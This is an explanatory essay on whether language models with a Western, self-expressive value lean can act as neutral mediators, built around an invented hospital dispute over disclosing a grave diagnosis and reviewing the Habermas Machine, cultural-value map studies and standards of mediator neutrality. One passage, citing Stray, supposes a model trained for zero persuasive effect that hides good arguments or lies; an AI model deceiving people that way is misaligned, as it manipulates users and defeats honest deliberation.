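# Can a Culturally Skewed Language Model Be a Neutral Mediator Between Cultures?

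## What a mediator does and how a language model does it

In mediation, an outsider helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. Diplomats, courts and companies have long used human mediators. In the past few years, researchers have begun to use large language models as mediators too. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn to generate text from enormous amounts of existing writing. On questions about values, they tend to answer as people do in Western societies that prize self-expression and individual choice. Can such a model mediate neutrally between people from different cultures?

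The question is hard because a mediator decides nothing but still has considerable influence. Both sides can refuse any text they dislike, but the mediator chooses words to describe the dispute and often drafts the compromises, so bias could enter without either side noticing. There is also no culturally neutral human mediator to compare the model with. WIPO's *Mediation*, a guide from the World Intellectual Property Organization for companies in dispute, tells them to consider which nationality their mediator should or should not have.

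### Mediation, arbitration, translation and advice

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines a mediator as a third party who helps others, with their consent, to work out agreements that all of them can accept. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a treaty on cross-border settlements, adds that the mediator lacks "the authority to impose a solution upon the parties" (quoted in a 2025 United Nations lecture). Mediation also depends on the parties' continuing consent. Under WIPO's rules, a party that has agreed to mediate can still leave after the first meeting.

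An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, has the power to decide. WIPO explains that each side in an arbitration argues its case to a tribunal, which rules under the applicable law. In a mediation, each side has to persuade the other, and the two may settle on grounds that a tribunal would ignore, such as how they want to work together afterwards. The American Arbitration Association launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes in September 2025. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the system summarizes the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and finalizes. A cultural skew in that draft could end up in the ruling, while either side can reject a mediator's skewed proposal.

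A translator has a narrower job than a mediator and only puts one side's words into the other side's language, without adding to them. WIPO treats these as separate roles, and parties who want to work in two languages pay for interpretation as well as for the mediator.

An adviser tells somebody what to do. *The Six Stage Model of Mediation* (Kuhl, 2017), a manual for the Supreme Court of Ohio, forbids mediators to give legal advice. The distinction between mediating and advising matters for chatbots because they usually give advice. One person describes a quarrel, and the model recommends something after hearing only that person's side. The distinction is less clear among human mediators than the manual suggests. WIPO recognizes "evaluative" mediation, in which the mediator gives a non-binding assessment of the dispute, as well as "facilitative" mediation, in which the mediator only helps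 the two sides understand each other and look for options.

### The diagnosis case

In the diagnosis case, an invented example, two hospital teams belong to one international network. Patients and staff move between their hospitals, so the network wants a single written rule on who hears first when tests show a patient is gravely ill. Side A holds that the doctor must tell the patient first. Side B holds that the doctor should tell the family first, and that the family should then decide how the patient finds out. Each side believes it is the one protecting the patient.

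"Side A" and "Side B" stand for positions, not nationalities. People within a culture disagree about a matter like this, and so do people within each team. Suppose a nurse on Side A once watched an abrupt disclosure go badly and would now rather have the family in the room, while a young oncologist on Side B thinks patients have a right to hear such news before anyone else. A mediator who assumed that everyone on a team agreed would misunderstand both of them.

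### The mediator's tasks

Manuals cut up the work differently, but it runs in much the same order in all of them. For the two hospital teams it would go roughly like this:

1. The mediator sets ground rules and gets both teams to accept them. WIPO singles out one choice at this point: whether everybody always meets together, or whether the mediator may also see each side alone, in a private meeting known as a caucus.
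2. The mediator hears each side. One team tells the story from its own point of view while the other listens without interrupting. Kuhl warns mediators against rushing to fill a silence.
3. The mediator names the issue, or more often draws up a list of issues, and asks the teams whether the list is complete. Kuhl wants the entries neutral and very short, on the pattern of "communication" or "needed repairs". "First conversation" might do for the hospitals.
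4. The mediator summarizes what each team has said and listens for the interest underneath the position. Side B's position is that the family hears first. Its interest may be that nobody should receive such news alone.
5. Proposals for common ground go on the table. The doctor could ask every patient on admission who should hear the results first, or could tell the patient and one chosen relative together.
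6. The teams object and the text changes. Kuhl suggests "what if" questions here (what if the relatives quarrel among themselves?), and the revising goes on until both teams accept the wording or give up.

Practice varies most on the fifth task. Kuhl leaves solutions to the parties. The mediator asks for suggestions, rewords them neutrally and writes down the agreed language as a mere "scrivener". The United Nations guidance gives mediators wide latitude to propose procedures, but their latitude to propose substance varies from case to case. Unlike Kuhl's mediator, the best-known language-model mediator writes every proposal itself.

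### The Habermas Machine, step by step

That mediator is the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested it with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five. The groups considered public policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the machine had to write one "group statement" that the members would endorse as strongly as possible.

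At the start of a round, each participant has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private. Most people give both a position and their reasons. Participants communicate only through the machine. Tessler and colleagues liken this to the work of a "caucus mediator", who meets each person alone before proposing anything.

Next, a language model called the generator takes all the opinions as input and drafts several candidate statements, which differ in wording and in how they combine the opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later account by much the same team, gives 32 as an example of the number of drafts.

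A second language model, the preference predictor, then estimates how each participant would rank the drafts. All it has to go on is what that person wrote: would somebody with this opinion agree with that statement? The designers trained it on rankings that earlier participants had made of real drafts. For each person it gives every draft a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that the person prefers one draft to the other. If drafts $x$ and $y$ have the scores $s_x$ and $s_y$, the chance that the person prefers $x$ is

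$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a chance of one half. Sorting the drafts by score yields the person's predicted ranking.

For a group of five, the machine now has five predicted ballots and needs an aggregation rule to turn them into one winner. The designers chose the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. It compares each pair of drafts by counting how many ballots rank one above the other. A draft that beats all its rivals head to head wins. Sometimes no draft does, because the majorities run in a circle: $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$, and $z$ beats $x$. The method then compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. The winner is the draft whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

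The Schulze method is useful here because a generator can easily write several drafts that are nearly the same. Suppose three people in a group of five want to lower the voting age and two do not, and the slate holds three near-identical drafts in favour and one against. If only first choices counted, the three supporters might each pick a different draft in favour, and the draft against would win with two votes even though a majority ranks it last. The Schulze method cannot elect that draft, because it loses to each of the others by three to two in head-to-head comparisons. Under this method, near-copies of a draft do not split its vote, a property voting theorists call independence of clones.

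Up to this point the election is only simulated. Participants then see a small set of the machine's statements, which they rate and rank. The same aggregation rule picks a winner from their actual rankings. Everyone then writes a critique of the winning statement, again in private. The generator uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to draft revised statements, which the participants then rank. In a final vote, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about fifteen minutes per question. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they preferred them to those of amateur human mediators somewhat more often than not.

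If the hospital teams used the machine, every doctor and nurse in the talks would write a paragraph, including the two who disagree with their own colleagues, and each paragraph would count. That is an advantage over a meeting in which two team leaders speak for everybody. However, the machine counts people without grouping them by side, so if Side A sent five people and Side B sent four, the aggregation rule would weigh all nine ballots equally.

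The machine did only some of a mediator's tasks. The researchers set the ground rules when they designed the procedure. They also chose the discussion questions. A language model suggested them, and the team vetted the suggestions to avoid provoking offensive comments, ending up with about 5,500. The machine could not check facts, keep people on topic or moderate a discussion. For the hospitals, a person would have to write the question before the machine could do anything.

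### General chatbots in the same role

The Habermas Machine, a 2024 design, has a generator and a preference predictor. Both are versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022, with extra training for these jobs. Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out that one could build the same system from general chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude, using written instructions instead of the extra training.

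Researchers now also use a simpler method, which is to tell one chatbot to mediate. This can leave out the slate and the simulated election, though Tessler and colleagues found that the election did more than any other part to win endorsement for the machine's statements. But a plain chatbot can converse with the parties. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) put two GPT-5 models from August 2025 into a live dispute between an online seller and a customer who believed he or she had received the wrong basketball jersey. After each message, the smaller model rated from one to ten whether the mediator should step in, and the larger model wrote a message if the score was above seven. The instructions listed reasons for stepping in, such as personal attacks, deadlock and misunderstanding, and told the model to be "neutral" and to guide the two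 toward a voluntary agreement.

These mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than human novices did. They also suggested trade-offs more often, though there was only marginal evidence that the disputants reached better joint deals as a result. The setting was easy in some ways. Every mediator, human or AI, could look up how much each disputant cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology, which real disputants tend to keep to themselves. A language model played the customer, and all the human participants lived in the United States. The experiment is good evidence that instructions alone can turn a general model into a working mediator, but it did not examine culture.

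Other researchers have begun to break conversational mediation into parts. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) deals with online flame wars. It has the model first judge a thread, identifying unfair claims and points of escalation, and then write a message to steer the users toward something constructive. *ProMediConv* (2026) covers legal disputes and divides the mediator's work into three stages, with eleven strategies to draw on.

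A mediator in a live conversation also has to know when to speak. The Habermas Machine avoids this problem by following a timetable. *CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill on quarrels between speakers from different countries. Six models read ten-turn dialogues and had to pick the one turn at which a mediator should step in. They were right between 11% and 36% of the time, while random guessing would have scored about 17%. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' tendency to choose a turn by its position in the dialogue, regardless of what the speakers were saying.

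Those scores are not a reliable measure of current models, since the six tested included Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both long since overtaken. The dialogues were also artificial. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and the "right" turn was the one at which the researchers' instructions made the speakers start to disagree. Three of the open models scored above 91% after training on the benchmark's own examples, so a model can learn timing, at least in this artificial form.

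## What cultural skew means and what has been measured

A model has a cultural skew if its answers, understanding or descriptions systematically match those of some cultures more than others. It can be skewed in any one of these ways without the others, and each would harm a mediation differently.

### Value lean, accuracy gap and default concepts

A *value lean* is a model's tendency to favour some answers to value questions over others. If somebody asked a model that leans towards individual choice which hospital rule was better, it would pick Side A's. Nobody asks a mediator that, but the same preference could affect its drafts. It might write five proposals in which the patient hears first, with various comforts for the family, and only one in which the family hears first. This would tilt the outcome towards Side A, though Side B can still refuse and has a fair chance of noticing the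 tilt, because everybody reads the drafts.

An *accuracy gap* means that a model understands or predicts people from some cultures less well than others. Suppose the model predicts that Side B will welcome a form on which patients can give up their right to hear a diagnosis. Side B's doctors might hate the idea, because a patient who has to sign one already suspects that something is wrong. The model has then written a worse proposal for Side B without favouring either side, and Side B must spend time on corrections that the other side doesn't need to make. A model whose predictions about Side B were random would have a large accuracy gap but no value lean.

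*Default concepts* are the categories a model uses when nobody has told it how to describe a dispute. For example, it might put the hospitals' disagreement under the heading "patient autonomy and its exceptions". Side B then has to argue for an exception, although its members see the matter as a family's duty to bear bad news together. This kind of skew does harm before anyone has proposed anything. It is also the hardest to notice, because two teams can argue under a heading for hours without asking where it came from.

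Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?*, came close to measuring default concepts. They had five models write interview scripts for a reporter talking to locals in ten countries, and another model judged whether the reporter spoke as an insider or an outsider. In scripts set in the United States, the reporter was an insider more than 88% of the time. GPT-4o's reporter was an outsider in 6.5% of the American scripts, 42% of the Chinese ones and 73% of those set in Papua New Guinea. Distinctive words in the American scripts included "inclusion" and "individualism", while those in the Chinese scripts included "piety", "lantern" and "dragon". A mediator with that habit might treat Side A's position as a principle and Side B's as a custom. However, the models are now old, four of the five were small, and writing interview questions is a different task from naming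 the issue in a dispute.

### The value map

Most of the research concerns the value lean, and much of it uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised the map to place whole countries by their residents' answers to surveys, chiefly the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981.

The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance, participation and quality of life. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which centre on religion, authority and family norms, to secular-rational values.

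Ten survey items determine a country's position, five for each axis. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists those for the horizontal axis: whether people rank security above self-expression, how happy they are, whether they think homosexuality is ever justifiable, whether they would sign a petition and whether they trust other people. The vertical axis is based on the importance of God, a preference for obedience and faith over independence in children, the justifiability of abortion, national pride and respect for authority.

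To get from ten items to two axes, researchers standardize each country's average answers and apply principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the countries differ most. They keep the two strongest, $PC_1$ and $PC_2$, and rescale them to match the published map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used 88 countries with complete data and this rescaling:

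$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

A higher $x$ means stronger self-expression values, and a higher $y$ means more secular values. To place a model, they asked it the same ten questions, told it to give only its answers without reasoning, and ran the answers through the same calculation.

None of the ten items is about illness, doctors or bad news. A model that scores strongly towards self-expression may well favour the patient's right to be told first, but that is a guess based on its answers about petitions, trust and homosexuality.

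### Where the models land

Tao and colleagues placed language models on this map in a widely cited 2024 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, the study compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with 107 countries, and all five models clustered near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao and colleagues attributed this to the training data and called for tests on openly available models.

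In 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad ran such tests on twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten landed in its self-expressive half, including four Chinese models (Yi-6B and three sizes of Qwen2.5). GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), close to the average of (3.35, 0.50) that Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models.

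The models agree much less on the vertical axis. Four of the ten are on the traditional side of the map's centre and six on the secular side, with values from −1.72 to 3.96. The models lean toward self-expression, but whether they also lean secular depends on the model, so the data support a narrower claim than "models are Western".

The refused questions were among those that most divide cultures. Llama3.1-8B did not answer whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable in any of thirty wordings of the questions. AceGPT-7B, which had extra training on Arabic text, refused the question on national pride. As a result, the only model in the study meant for Arabic speakers could not be placed on the map. As an illustration only, Nguyen and Ahmad replaced its missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This placed AceGPT-7B near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle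 Eastern or North African country nearby.

That result counts against the simple idea that a model takes on the values of its builders or of the language it learned from. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, so the Chinese and Arabic models might have answered differently in Chinese or Arabic.

### How far to trust the coordinates

A model's answer to a survey question can change because of chance or because somebody worded the prompt differently. Nguyen and Ahmad set out to compare that wobble with the differences between models. For a model $m$ and a question $q$, they defined a noise-to-signal ratio:

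$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of a model's answers when it gets an identical prompt ten times and only the random numbers that vary its output change. $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread across thirty wordings of the instructions, ten each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The denominator, $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, is the spread of the different models' average answers to that question. A ratio above one means that a single model's answers vary more across runs or wordings than the average answers vary across models.

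Twelve models and ten questions make 120 model-question pairs, and 117 remained after refusals. The noise exceeded the signal in 49 of those (42%), and the highest noise-to-signal ratio was 5.56.

| Model | Self-expression ($x$) | Secular-rational ($y$) | Questions with more noise than signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
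| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | none | 4 of 9 |

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5-3B hardly moved. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved models further toward the self-expressive and secular corner. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer on homosexuality differed from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings, although the model looks steady in the table. A mediator also works from written instructions, so whoever writes them might shift its values unintentionally.

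These figures are easy to over-read because the denominator compares models only with other models, not with human cultures. Suppose twelve models give average answers between 8 and 9 on a ten-point question, and rewording moves each of them by half a point. The ratio is then above one because the models barely differ. But if people in some country average 3, every model is still far from them. A ratio above one means we often can't say which of two models is more self-expressive, but it gives little reason to doubt a lean that all the models share. That shared lean is the bigger worry for the hospital teams, and averaging several models' coordinates would not remove it.

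*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a more serious doubt. The study tested five large models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. To check stability, the researchers used 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries, and reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between the countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

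In one case, the format seems to have created the preference. An earlier study found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they forced the model to choose, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time.

They also asked whether a culture's position on a few issues predicts its position on others. Using Geert Hofstede's six dimensions, another standard scheme for comparing national cultures, they grouped 65 countries by all six and then by fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, in both the human survey data and the models' answers. Ten general items may therefore be a poor basis for inferring a rule about disclosure in the diagnosis case.

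Steering the models also worked poorly. When Khan and colleagues prompted them to answer as people from a given country would, their answers were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimized prompt reduced that to about twice as far. The answers of people in another country, such as Brazil, would therefore have been a better guide to what Jordanians think than the models' answers were.

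*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that models still have a stable lean. It replaced survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible courses of action, and gave them to twenty models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian ones. Each scenario put the model in one of four roles. Models chose the emancipative or secular side 57% of the time when acting as somebody's agent, 62% when choosing on a person's behalf, 67% when giving advice and 80% when judging another person's behaviour. Although these shares depended heavily on the role, the ranking of the models was more stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, but models in the middle of the ranking changed position considerably. Translating the scenarios into Russian changed the scores by only three or four percentage points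 on average.

In that design, the emancipative or secular option usually came second, and the order never changed in the main experiment, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal than it is. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but its details are lost. The ranking is decent evidence that some models lean further than others, but the percentages deserve less weight.

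The direction of the cultural skew is fairly well established for the models tested. A model's exact position on the map is of little use unless it is reported with the prompt, the role and a margin of error.

### Newer models and prompts that name a country

Telling a model whom it is dealing with might correct its cultural lean. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that earlier work by Tao and colleagues found that naming a nationality in the prompt improved the later GPT models' answers for 71% to 81% of countries.

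*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026) tested four prompts on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country. The first prompt only put the question in the local language. The second mentioned that the user came from the country. The third told the model to answer as a person from there, and the fourth asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

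At baseline, GPT-5.4's answers differed from people's real answers by about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mentioning the user's country reduced that gap by less than 0.01, asking the model to answer as a local reduced it by 0.03, and asking it to predict a local's answer reduced it by 0.07. Prediction also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, while Claude improved by about 0.02 with each of the three methods. Changing only the language slightly widened the gap for three of the four models. The gains were largest on conspicuous subjects such as religion and gender roles, and small on democracy and trust in institutions.

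This is moderately encouraging for a mediator, because its preference predictor makes forecasts, and most of these models do best when asked to forecast. But even the best prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap, and a chatbot given a doctor's Egyptian nationality will not adjust much on its own. Nationality would be a poor guide to individual participants anyway, since a national average would not reflect the view of the young oncologist on Side B who wants patients to hear first.

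In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested the most recent models in this group of studies: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked each model what share of a population would choose each answer to the ten map items, covering 40 countries. When the prompt named a country, the models were off by 0.15 to 0.24 on average, on a map with its own scale where the typical country lies 0.40 from the centre. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the error rose to between 0.49 and 0.62. Guessing the world average every time would have been more accurate, so the models' answers for people in general are themselves skewed.

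These were forecasts about other people, so the errors are part of the accuracy gap, but they are in the same direction as the value lean. Qwen, GPT and Claude all placed countries closer to the self-expression end than the surveys do, Qwen by 0.12 and Claude by 0.04. Gemini did not, so the tendency is no longer universal, at least in this kind of task. On the vertical axis, three of the models erred toward tradition and Qwen erred toward secularism.

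The gap also varied by country, with average error ranging from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five worst cases. The models' descriptions were also somewhat out of date. For countries whose values had changed, Claude's description matched a survey that was, on average, seven years older than the latest one, and Gemini's matched one four and a half years older. If attitudes to disclosure were changing quickly in Side B's country, a model might attribute outdated attitudes to the people in the talks.

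Picking a model from the right country does not necessarily fix an accuracy gap. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested small models from the United States, Poland and China on simulated respondents from those countries, and none of the models did best on its own country. China's Qwen3-4B did worst of all on Chinese respondents. They then retrained the Polish model on its five worst cases. All five improved, but the model's largest errors shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

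### From survey answers to conduct

All these results come from survey questions or choices between fixed options. A mediator has to summarize, reword and draft, and a model with a cultural skew in its survey answers may not show the same skew in those tasks. Studies of related tasks suggest that the connection is weak.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 set-ups of openly available models on the same 5,144 situations. A model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote a response of its own. It also filled in a separate 40-item questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and self-direction. In the 17 set-ups with usable data, ratings matched choices fairly well, and the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half.

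A model's ranking of the ten values on the questionnaire, however, was almost unrelated to their order in its free writing. The median correlation across 14 set-ups was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. This may be partly due to measurement, since the questionnaire dealt with different situations from the writing task and the programs that detected values in the text often disagreed with each other. When the ratings and the writing concerned the same situations, the correlation was 0.43. Still, most claims of cultural skew rest on general questionnaires, and this one barely predicted what the models wrote.

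Advice is closer to mediation, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested how well models' advice matches the values they state. It used 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for advice. The model first stated which of Schwartz's ten values it would encourage, discourage or leave alone. Then it wrote the advice, and a separate model judged which values the advice supported. On a scale where perfect agreement scores 1 and random labels score about 0.30, GPT-4o scored 0.45. Its score fell to 0.42 when it reasoned in writing first. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also did worse with reasoning, and only Gemini-3-Flash did slightly better.

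Self-direction, the value closest to Side A's case in the hospital example, was among those that GPT-4o most often said it would encourage. But its advice on self-direction matched those statements about as often as chance would predict. A survey of the model's values would therefore have suggested a bias toward Side A that might not have appeared consistently, or at all, in its advice.

Other experiments have also found weak links between the values models state and how they judge actions or behave. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared values elicited from models with the models' ratings of actions, such as taking elderly parents into the home or finding them a care facility nearby. Didenko and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, with some negative. They also cite a study by Kovač and colleagues that found correlations below 0.3 between models' stated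 values and their behaviour in a donation task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 human participants and found only limited agreement, in both groups, between the values they declared and the ones their decisions expressed.

A model with a strong lean on the map might still mediate quite evenly, since the parties' own words would fill most of its prompt and its instructions would tell it to be neutral. It's also possible that a model that looks balanced on the map could describe every dispute in one side's vocabulary, which none of the ten items would detect. The experiments on advice and choice don't show whether either happens, because none of them had a model mediate between two parties. A direct test would give a model the two hospital teams' statements many times, vary their order and wording, and count how often its summaries and drafts favor Side A.

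## What neutrality can mean for a mediator

Counting how often a model's drafts favour Side A requires deciding what an even set of drafts would look like, and mediators do not agree on this. *Does Nationality Influence Neutrality?* (Katsoris, 2016) compares codes of conduct for mediators and finds that many define "neutral" and "impartial" badly, or in ways that contradict each other. The World Trade Organization's rules use "impartial" several times without defining it.

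People use "neutrality" to mean at least six things: having no stake in the outcome, having no view on the issue, applying the same rules to everyone, staying equally close to both sides, leaving the balance between them unchanged, and winning equal approval from both. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### No stake and no view

A mediator has no stake in a dispute if they gain and lose nothing however it ends. A consultant who hopes to sell the hospitals a family-counselling service has a stake in Side B's rule. A language model has no stake of its own, since it earns no fee and will never be a patient. Its developer might have one, for instance if one of the hospitals were a large customer, and so might whoever writes the model's instructions. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules can cover both.

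Having no view is a separate standard from having no connection to the parties, since a retired judge with no connection to either hospital could still be certain that patients should hear first. Ozell Sutton, a mediator interviewed for Civil Rights Mediation, said he was "not neutral to injustice" but was neutral about taking sides, like an umpire. So this standard has a strict version, in which the mediator holds no view, and a looser one, in which the mediator has a view but doesn't press it.

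The law professor Joseph Stulberg thinks that mediators must be neutral about the outcome, and that treating people alike is no substitute. The main example in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (Stulberg, 2012) is a tenant who has withheld two months' rent because the landlord painted the walls white instead of the promised dark blue. In most American courts the tenant would lose. A mediator could still explore a deal in which, say, the tenant repaints the flat and the landlord forgives the unpaid rent. Suppose the mediator instead announces that the tenant has no legal case and must pay, and offers only to work out the instalments. That mediator is impartial, because they would tell any tenant in the same position the same thing, but they have already decided how the dispute should end.

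A model could put Side B at a disadvantage while treating both sides the same way. It might ask both hospital teams how their proposals protect the patient's right to know. Side A's rule already meets that standard, so only Side B has to justify its proposal. A transcript would still show that each team got the same question and the same number of follow-ups.

### The same rules or the same distance

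Stulberg defines impartial treatment as applying the relevant rules identically to everybody in a similar position. The Habermas Machine appears to do this, since everybody gets the same five minutes to write. But suppose the hospitals hold their talks in English, a second language for most of Side B. Five minutes is then enough for Side A's doctors to explain their reasons, while Side B's doctors write something shorter and vaguer, and the drafts will reflect the difference.

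Such a mediator fails the standard of equidistance, which requires it to end up equally close to both sides. It must understand both equally well and give each as much support as it needs to take part. Here that could mean giving Side B ten minutes, letting its members write in their own language, or asking them more questions. By the standard of identical treatment, Side A could rightly call this favouritism.

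*Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) describes such a complaint, which the researchers caught on video while taping thirty mediation sessions for another purpose. In one session, a woman they call Sheila wanted $250 and a CD player back from a co-worker, Doreen. Sheila fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a monotone, while Doreen was calm and attentive. The mediator, an experienced professional, helped Sheila along with questions and remarked more than once on how stressful it all must be. The mediator had invited Sheila to speak by asking "What's been going on?", but asked Doreen to respond to what Sheila had said and to tell what happened "as she sees it". Doreen eventually asked why only Sheila's stress mattered. The mediator denied taking sides and argued with Doreen, and the session ended there.

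Garcia and colleagues think the mediator saw Sheila as the weaker party and was trying to even things up. This is an inference from the tape, but it fits what happened. They consider perfectly symmetrical treatment neither possible nor desirable. In their view, the mediator's mistake was helping Sheila without saying so, because Doreen couldn't object at the time or say that she needed help too.

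Mediators in civil wars face the same problem. Svensson (2013) writes in *Research on Bias in Mediation* that a mediator who treats a government and a rebel group alike may weaken the rebels, while one who tries to equalize the two will seem to be on the rebels' side. Norway helped the Tamil Tigers develop the capacity to take part in the Sri Lankan peace process, and the Sinhalese majority came to see Norway as partial. Hussein (2025), in *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution?*, calls this a paradox because equal treatment can entrench an inequality, but correcting the inequality requires treating the parties unequally.

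For the hospitals, announcing the help would remove a good part of the conflict. A rule like "Anyone writing in a second language gets twice the time" applies to everybody, including a foreign-born nurse on Side A, so both teams could accept it at the start. Somebody still has to decide which disadvantages earn help. Language is an easy case, but it is harder to say what a mediator owes a junior doctor who won't contradict a superior in writing.

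A model that understands Side B less accurately than Side A creates a disadvantage of its own. If it asks each team the same number of questions, it will understand Side B's position less well. To understand both positions equally well, it would have to question Side B more, and Side A would see the other team getting most of the attention. The model's developers caused this inequality, and neither team can see it from its own half of the conversation.

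Some writers would drop the idea of distance altogether. Gaffney, in *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation*, considers "multipartiality" as a better word for what mediators do when they support a weaker party. A multipartial mediator is on everybody's side. Wolters Kluwer's *Towards a greater global understanding of what mediators do* uses "omnipartial" for much the same thing, in contrast to an outsider who is on nobody's side. A chatbot could easily work this way, spending an hour in private with each hospital team to help it make its best case. But if the model has learned Side A's arguments better, that hour will help Side A more.

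### Leaving the balance unchanged

Neutrality of effect means that neither side's position gains from the mediator's presence. It is the least workable of the six standards, though it sounds like the most objective because it depends on results rather than intentions.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) objects to the idea that a chatbot answering political questions is neutral only if it has no effect on how people vote. A developer could train a model to meet that standard by penalizing any measured effect on votes, but the model would then work to stop people changing their minds. It would hide good arguments, or lie, because the training doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for a change. Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage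 points. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, although they were told to include their own subjective thoughts. Stray holds that the shift alone doesn't prove bias, because that depends on whether the models persuaded people with sound arguments or by leaving things out.

In the diagnosis case, suppose neither team has ever asked its patients what they want. A good mediator would suggest a survey. If most patients turned out to want to hear the news themselves, the mediator's suggestion would have strengthened Side A's position. Under strict neutrality of effect, the mediator should not have suggested the survey.

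It is also unclear what the outcome should be compared with. Without a mediator, the larger hospital might impose its rule, and a mediator who preserved that balance of power would be serving the larger hospital. A looser standard makes more sense, in which the mediator may change the outcome, but not through omissions, slanted wording or pressure that falls on one side. Applying this standard requires judging what counts as slanted rather than measuring results.

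### Equal approval

Stray proposes to let the people on each side judge whether an answer is neutral. Under this definition, an answer on a controversial topic is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say that it fairly includes their perspective, and if that percentage is as high as possible. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

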